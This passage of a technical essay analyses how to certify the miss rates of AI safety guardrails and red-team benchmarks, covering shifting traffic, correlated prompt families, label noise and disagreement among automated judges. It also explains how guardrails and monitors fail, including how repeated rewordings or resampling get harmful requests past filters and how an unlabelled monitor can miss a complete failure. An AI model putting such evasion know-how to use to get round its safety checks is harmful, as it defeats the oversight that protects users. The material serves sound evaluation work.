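For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when each data set was left out in turn. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for individual data sets varied much more. When HarmBench was left out, the Llama probe caught 42.8% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. When InjecAgent was left out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the harmful prompts in InjecAgent, but a probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of them.

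Some of the classifiers' success may come from recognising the data set instead of the harm. Six of the data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for these, knowing a prompt's source is enough to know its label. A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy. This would explain only part of the fall, because the fall was also large on data sets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Removing 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

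Fomin didn't test trees, so the fall may be larger or smaller for them. But Reflex-Guard's training data would reward the same shortcut. All its harmful training prompts came from Anthropic's red-team collection and all its harmless ones from AlpacaEval, so a split based on AlpacaEval's style would appear to detect harm. The harmless test prompts also came from AlpacaEval, so the false-alarm rate couldn't reveal this shortcut.

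Leaving out whole data sets gives a better idea of how much a miss rate can vary, but it certifies little. Even if the next attack collection came from the same source as the six all-malicious ones, the probe would have about a one-in-seven chance of doing worse on it than on any of them. Fomin also warns that the method measures differences between fixed collections, not resistance to attackers who adapt.

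### Labelling live traffic

If the test set is a labelled random sample of the operator's own harmful traffic, Q is the same as P, and no linking assumption is needed for the period the sample covers. The 299 clean labels are then enough again, although finding that many harmful prompts in live traffic is expensive.

A smaller live sample can still be worth having. If the classifier catches all of 59 random harmful prompts from live traffic, that certifies a miss rate of at most 5%. Certifying the same rate with a red-team set requires it to catch all of 598 prompts, and also requires the assumption that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in P as in the red-team set. If one live prompt in 10,000 is harmful, finding 59 harmful ones takes about 590,000 random draws. The red-team set therefore needs far less labelling, but its guarantee depends on an assumption that may be false.

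Live traffic also changes. A certificate from March covers April only if the operator assumes a limit on how much the traffic has changed since. Attackers contribute to the change, because they stop using prompts that the guardrail blocks.

### One certificate for each attack family

Suppose harmful traffic consists of K families of attack, and P and Q differ only in how common each family is. With p_k for the share of family k in P and m_k for its miss rate,

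miss rate on P = p_1 m_1 + p_2 m_2 + … + p_K m_K.

If the miss rate is at most 1% in every family, it is also at most 1% in any mixture of them, so the operator doesn't need to know each family's share.

For ten families, this takes 299 prompts from each, or 2,990 in all, provided the operator issues the certificate only when all ten tests are clean. The operator doesn't need to divide δ by ten, because if the certificate is false, at least one family has a miss rate above 1%, and that family has less than a 5% chance of passing its own test. The total is close to the 2,995 labels needed for a ratio of 10, because no family in an even mixture of ten can become more than ten times as common. To certify whichever families pass, even when others fail, the operator must divide δ by ten, and each family then needs 528 prompts.

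A certificate for the overall error rate gives a much weaker guarantee for rare groups. Rahman and colleagues prove that limiting the overall error rate to α allows an error rate of up to α/p in a group that makes up a share p of the population. In their data, about 12% of fields set the target of an action, such as an email's recipient, so an overall limit of 1% allowed an error rate of about 8% in that group. On one benchmark, a filter with an overall error rate of 2.9% let through every attacked target field.

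Rare families may have too few examples for their own certificates. Rahman and colleagues had only 91 fields containing credentials across six language models, which supports a limit of about 3%. Reflex-Guard's 60 GCG prompts and 100 Base64 prompts would support limits of 4.9% and 3.0% if they were independent draws.

The certificates also don't cover attack families missing from the list. If such attacks make up 5% of harmful traffic, the overall miss rate could be almost 6% even if every listed family is certified at 1%. Each family must also be narrow enough that its prompts are alike in P and Q. "Encoded prompts" would fail this requirement if Q contained only Base64 prompts.

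### Conformal thresholds and monitoring

Conformal risk control, which limits the average error, assumes that future examples come from the same population as the labelled ones. If the populations differ, its guarantee weakens by the total variation distance between them, as an ordinary certificate's does. Rahman and colleagues prove this and add that resetting the threshold on labelled examples from the new population removes the extra term.

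In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, separate thresholds for each type of field stayed within a 2% limit in all eight tests on new attacks or new language models, without adjustment. A single conformal threshold for all fields did so only 57.5% of the time. Fixed thresholds for each type did just as well as conformal ones, so the improvement came from separating the fields by type. The safer filter also altered or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. Rahman and colleagues don't call the unadjusted results certificates.

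Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found that the method fails under larger shifts. Language models extracted names from text or answered questions, and each answer was released or withheld based on a threshold. Kotte ran 16 tests that set the threshold on one data set and used it on another. In 14 of those tests, the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit. An adaptive version, which moves the threshold after each result, also failed in 14 tests at all seven adjustment speeds.

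Adaptation worked much better for gradual change than for transfers between data sets. When Kotte split data sets by their original order to imitate drift over time, the fixed threshold broke the limit in 15 of 25 cases and the adaptive one in 1. The difference arises partly because a system with a higher error rate must abstain more often. If it would be wrong on a share μ of all cases and the limit is α, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. In the transfers between data sets, μ ranged from 40% to 84%, so a 10% limit required abstaining on at least a third of cases at the low end and 82% at the high end. A guardrail that refers doubtful prompts to human reviewers faces the same trade-off between errors and referrals.

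A monitor that was given the correct answer for every case, including those on which it abstained, stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. Kotte proves that labels on released answers alone can't support such a guarantee under arbitrary shifts. Guardrail operators often have even less useful labels, because reviewers tend to look at prompts that the guardrail blocked, while every miss is among the prompts it passed. Labelling all the passed prompts would make the guardrail pointless, so in practice the operator has to label a random sample of them and accept a delay in noticing new misses.

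Monitoring traffic without labelling it takes less work but can overlook a complete failure. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and all the harmful prompts switch to a new attack that lands in one leaf the classifier labels harmless, so the miss rate jumps to 100%. If that leaf normally receives 5% of all traffic, its share rises only to 5.01%. Over a million prompts, chance alone moves the share by about 0.02 percentage points, twice as much as the attack does.

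## How many independent trials and correct labels a red-team set contains

The 299 prompts that certify a 1% miss rate must be drawn independently and labelled correctly. Red-team sets rarely meet either condition. Their prompts come in groups that share a source, a template or an author, and labellers often disagree about what is harmful.

### Families of related prompts

Eight rewordings of one harmful prompt make the same request and tend to have similar embeddings, so a tree-based guardrail that catches one will probably catch the rest. They therefore provide less information than eight different requests would. Prompts written from a template have the same problem. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that Anthropic collected from 324 crowdworkers, some of whom produced many attacks by changing two words in a fixed request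 for an insult. An attacker's successive attempts are also related, because each one builds on what the last one revealed.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same family, where the outcome is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. At ρ = 0 the prompts are independent, and at ρ = 1 the whole family gets the same verdict. If each prompt has probability p of getting through, the number of misses in a family of m prompts has variance

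mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would estimate the miss rate equally well.

Ahmed and colleagues expanded 100 JailbreakBench prompts to 800 for Reflex-Guard's test, an average of eight per family. At ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 4.5, so the 800 prompts count as about 178 independent prompts. They would count as about 471 at ρ = 0.1 and 100 at ρ = 1. Adding more rewordings would help little, because at ρ = 0.5 a hundred families can never count as more than 200 independent prompts.

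The 800 Bengali prompts came from 315 originals and count as about 452 independent prompts at the same ρ. If the other 968 harmful test prompts are independent, the full set of 2,568 estimates the miss rate about as precisely as 1,100 independent prompts. The bound on the XGBoost version's miss rate then rises only from 6.5% to about 7%, because 1,100 prompts are still more than enough to measure a rate near 6%.

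The loss of independent trials can be far larger within a single attack family. Most of Reflex-Guard's 60 DrAttack prompts had nearly identical scores. If their shared framing determines the verdict, they amount to one trial, and catching all of them would show only that the family's miss rate is at most 95%, compared with at most 4.9% if the prompts were independent.

Even a tiny correlation within a large family can greatly reduce the number of independent trials. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, about 620 each. If two attacks by the same worker had a correlation of just 0.01, those 31,000 attacks would count as about 4,300 independent trials. Families can also be nested. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 students held 1,364 conversations with a language model, each containing about three adversarial prompts, so the number of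 independent trials could be anywhere from 48 to about 4,000.

Standard collections contain unintended families of similar prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, includes several dozen that amount to asking how to build a bomb. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also found that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially.

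Evidence on the size of ρ comes from systems other than tree-based guardrails. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded language models' replies and ran them through six guardrails built on language models. Between 36% and 75% of the replies that a guardrail had confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of confidently safe replies had a rewording that was rated unsafe. The verdicts within a family are therefore related but not identical.

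*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested language models on sets of five paraphrases. On average, 53% of the sets got only safe replies, 21% only unsafe ones and 25% a mixture. If those averages described a single model, ρ would be between about 0.65 and 0.8. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) used questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 variants built from each rule. It measured a correlation of about 0.9 among variants of the same rule, so the design effect was about 40.

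### Allowing for misses that cluster

The effective sample size describes how much an average varies, but a clean test depends on the probability of seeing no misses. Kaur therefore treats putting the reduced count into a binomial formula as only a rough approximation. The reduced count also doesn't show how the misses are spread across families. Eight misses in one family may reflect a single weakness, while eight misses in eight families suggest a broader problem.

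The beta-binomial model deals with both points. It gives each family its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a spread that depends on ρ. Given that rate, the prompts in the family are independent. When ρ = 0.5, the probability that a family of m prompts produces no misses is

(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/m).

For small p, the first version of a prompt counts in full, the second counts as half a prompt, the third as a third, and so on. Eight versions add up to about 2.7. If a guardrail caught all 800 expanded JailbreakBench prompts, the upper bound on its miss rate would depend heavily on the method:

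| Treatment of the 800 prompts | Bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 800 independent prompts | 0.37% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 | 1.1% |
| Binomial formula with 178 prompts | 1.7% |
| Binomial formula with 100 families | 3.0% |

The reduced count is too conservative here, but the beta-binomial result requires knowing ρ. We can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, which doesn't show whether misses cluster. Counting families avoids the need for ρ, since the 3.0% bound holds whatever the correlation within families, provided the original prompts were drawn independently. Certifying a 1% bound this way takes 299 families.

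Clustering also affects thresholds set from labelled scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) estimates that 25,028 scores from 500 questions are worth about 800 to 1,300 independent scores for setting a threshold.

### Eight red-team suites

In July 2026, Kaur applied the calculation for tests with no harmful replies to eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. The table gives the probability that a model with a given rate of harmful replies produces none during the test. Kaur calls this outcome false certification.

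| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to certify a harm rate of 1%, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce no harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time.

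These figures assume independent prompts. Kaur warns that with families of 25 prompts and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size falls to 29% of the nominal size. Under the beta-binomial model, this clustering would raise AdvBench's false-certification probability at a 1% harm rate from 0.5% to 7.6%, above the usual 5% limit.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one, so a suite large enough to certify a model can be too small to show that the next version is safer. In Kaur's simulations, the suites had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

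Kaur also measures how far a result should shift belief between a harm rate p and half that rate. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this is about 1/14, so a clean result strongly favours the lower rate. With p = 0.1% it is 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply when p is above about 0.13%, and weaker below that. The comparison is less favourable to benchmarks than it sounds, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520, so seeing just one also favours the lower rate.

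#### When the attacker adapts

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial when the attacker learns from each reply, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting the prompts separately would make one failed campaign appear to give a bound of 3%.

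A campaign can still be worth thousands of fixed prompts if it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that it succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then provides

log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. In Kaur's illustration, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 give 3.17 bits, which makes an unsafe system nine times less likely relative to an acceptable one. Fixed prompts that elicit harm from an unsafe model 0.1% of the time, and from an acceptable one half as often, would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that.

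If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence either way, even though the attack usually succeeds. Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. For a guardrail, this could be a version with a deliberate gap in its training data. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such controls but almost never publish the attack's success rate against them.

#### Distance from ordinary traffic

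Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, using words and word pairs in one comparison and embeddings in the other. Average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 within the benchmarks but only about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

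LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use, so for a guardrail the measured gap matters mainly for the false-alarm rate. The miss rate concerns harmful traffic, and Kaur knew of no large public sample of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks and drew no conclusion about how closely they match.

#### What carries over to classifiers

All eight suites test language models that generate text. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither directly measures how often a model produces harm. The binomial calculations and the design effect also apply to a guardrail if its miss rate replaces the harm rate and only harmful prompts are counted. The conclusions about particular suites apply to guardrails only by analogy, because they are based on harm rates such as 1%, and the tree-based guardrails described earlier often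 miss far more than 1% of harmful prompts.

Language models sample their replies at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Kaur cites Anthropic's test of Claude 2 on 328 prompts with five replies each. Anthropic reported four problem prompts but not how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. A trained tree ensemble, by contrast, always gives the same verdict on identical input, so running a prompt twice adds no information.

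### One try or 392

An attack success rate can measure the share of tries that succeed or the share of goals the attacker eventually reaches. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (January 2026) argue that many published comparisons mix the two. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own method after generating 392 replies per harmful request and keeping the one that looked most harmful. It reported 31% for GCG, using one reply per request. If each independent try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time.

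Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeating a request is enough to jailbreak a model. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, which an earlier study had ranked among the safest models, and sampled 50 replies to each with a setting that made the replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Most of the specialised jailbreaks in the earlier study had success rates below 60% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

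Rewording a request to a guardrail is equivalent to drawing another sample. Reflex-Guard's XGBoost version missed 5.7% of individual test prompts. If rewordings were independent, an attacker who tried 50 versions of a request would get at least one through 95% of the time. With ρ = 0.5 in the beta-binomial model, the attacker would succeed 23% of the time. Correlation within families makes testing less informative, but it also makes simple rewording less effective as an attack. The 5.7% miss rate can't be compared with an attack success rate unless both are measured with the same number of tries per request.

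### Sets that keep only successful attacks

Some benchmarks contain only attacks that worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) presents 4,700 attacks from a public competition, with up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) does the same with 2,679 attacks and up to nine per combination.

Such sets help find weaknesses, but they omit failed attempts, so they can't be used to estimate the success rate of attacks. The caps also change the mix of attack methods, because a method that worked a thousand times may contribute no more examples than one that worked five times.

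Selection can also make equally good guardrails look very different. Suppose guardrails A and B each miss 500 of the same 10,000 attacks, a miss rate of 5%, and 200 attacks get past both. If the organisers keep only the 500 attacks that got past A, the miss rate on the resulting set is 100% for A and 40% for B.

If an automated judge decides which attacks worked, keeping only the attacks it marks as successful also raises the share of wrong labels. When 1% of attempts succeed and the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, about half of the attacks in the set never worked. The organisers of the 2025 competition applied a stricter judge before choosing their 4,700 attacks, which should reduce this problem.

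### When labels are wrong

Let η be the share of test labels that are wrong. A guardrail that makes a mistake either disagrees with the label or agrees with a wrong one, so

true error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the labels + η.

With η = 5%, a guardrail that agrees with all 299 labels could therefore still have an error rate of 6%, not 1%. Suppose labellers mark 50 subtle prompts out of 1,000 harmful ones as harmless, and a guardrail trained on similar labels learns to pass them. If it catches the other 950, it scores perfectly while missing 5% of harmful prompts. More labels of the same quality wouldn't reveal this, so an error bound below the labellers' error rate is unsupported without a correction.

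A correction needs an assumption about how the mistakes are related. If label errors are unrelated to the guardrail's errors, then

disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate.

With η = 5%, even a perfect guardrail would disagree with 5% of the labels. It would have about a one in five million chance of agreeing with 299 in a row, so agreement on all 299 would suggest either that the labels are more accurate than supposed or that the guardrail reproduces the labelling errors.

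Automated judges usually make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Suppose a judge checks a sample of the prompts that a guardrail passed, and a share α of them is truly harmful. Let TPR be the share of harmful prompts that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags. Then, in the form Chouldechova and colleagues use,

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Solving for α gives

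α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. If a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% flags 5.5% of the sample, the corrected α is 0.6%. But α is 1.2% if the FPR is really 4.5%, and zero if it is 5.5%. Measuring an FPR near 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 harmless prompts with reliable human labels. Certifying a 1% rate directly takes 1,693 human labels, even with ten failures among them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as TPR and FPR get closer, and that calibration data from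 a different population can badly bias it.

The correction requires more than the judge's accuracy. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The observed success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

Repeated tries make false positives more damaging. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that each extra try gives the judge another chance to mistake a failed attack for a success. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe reply, an attack with 392 tries will appear to succeed 98% of the time against a model that never produces anything harmful.

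### How much labellers and judges disagree

If each example has one correct label, two labellers who disagree on a share d of the examples have an average error rate of at least d/2. Finding this minimum doesn't require deciding who was right.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same prompt–reply pairs and agreed on 92.6% of them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two language models used as labellers gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of examples from the BeaverTails data set. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a data set for training guardrails, and agreed with 72.5% of the original labels.

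| Labels compared | Disagreement | Average error rate at least |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, on prompt–reply pairs | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Two language models, on BeaverTails | 10–20% | 5–10% |
| New and original labels, on WildGuardMix | 27.5% | 13.8% |

None of these label sets could support a 1% certificate without correction. In WildGuardMix, relabelling changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. A red-team set is therefore likely to have more label errors than a set drawn from ordinary traffic.

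People sometimes disagree about labels because they define harm differently, not because they are careless. The miss rate then depends on the policy used, so a certificate has to specify that policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. A guardrail that passed the two allowed prompts would be right under that policy, but the test would count two misses.

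Labels made for one task can also be wrong for another. In the study of prompt–reply pairs, labels based on the prompt alone matched the two people's verdicts on the whole exchange only 57% and 61% of the time, mostly because models had replied safely to malicious prompts. Labels for a guardrail that screens prompts can't simply be reused for one that screens replies.

The choice of automated judge can change a study's conclusion about which model is more vulnerable. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two language models under GCG attacks. One author labelled 4.2% of the first model's replies and 5.0% of the second's as successful attacks, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier rated the first model more vulnerable, and OpenAI's moderation tool rated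 the second more vulnerable. High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about most of the successful attacks. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies, mostly obviously failed attacks, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the author had labelled as successes.

Judges may do even worse on attacks chosen because a judge flagged them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had rated harmful. The published counts imply that people agreed with the judge in 22% of cases, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were barely better than chance. Because the first judge had already removed most obvious refusals, these results don't measure accuracy on an ordinary mixture of replies.

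Combining judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. Human labellers can share errors too, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to mislead one labeller may also mislead the others. If three labellers each made independent errors on 5% of prompts, their majority vote would be wrong on only 0.7%, but the vote removes far fewer errors when the same prompts mislead all three.
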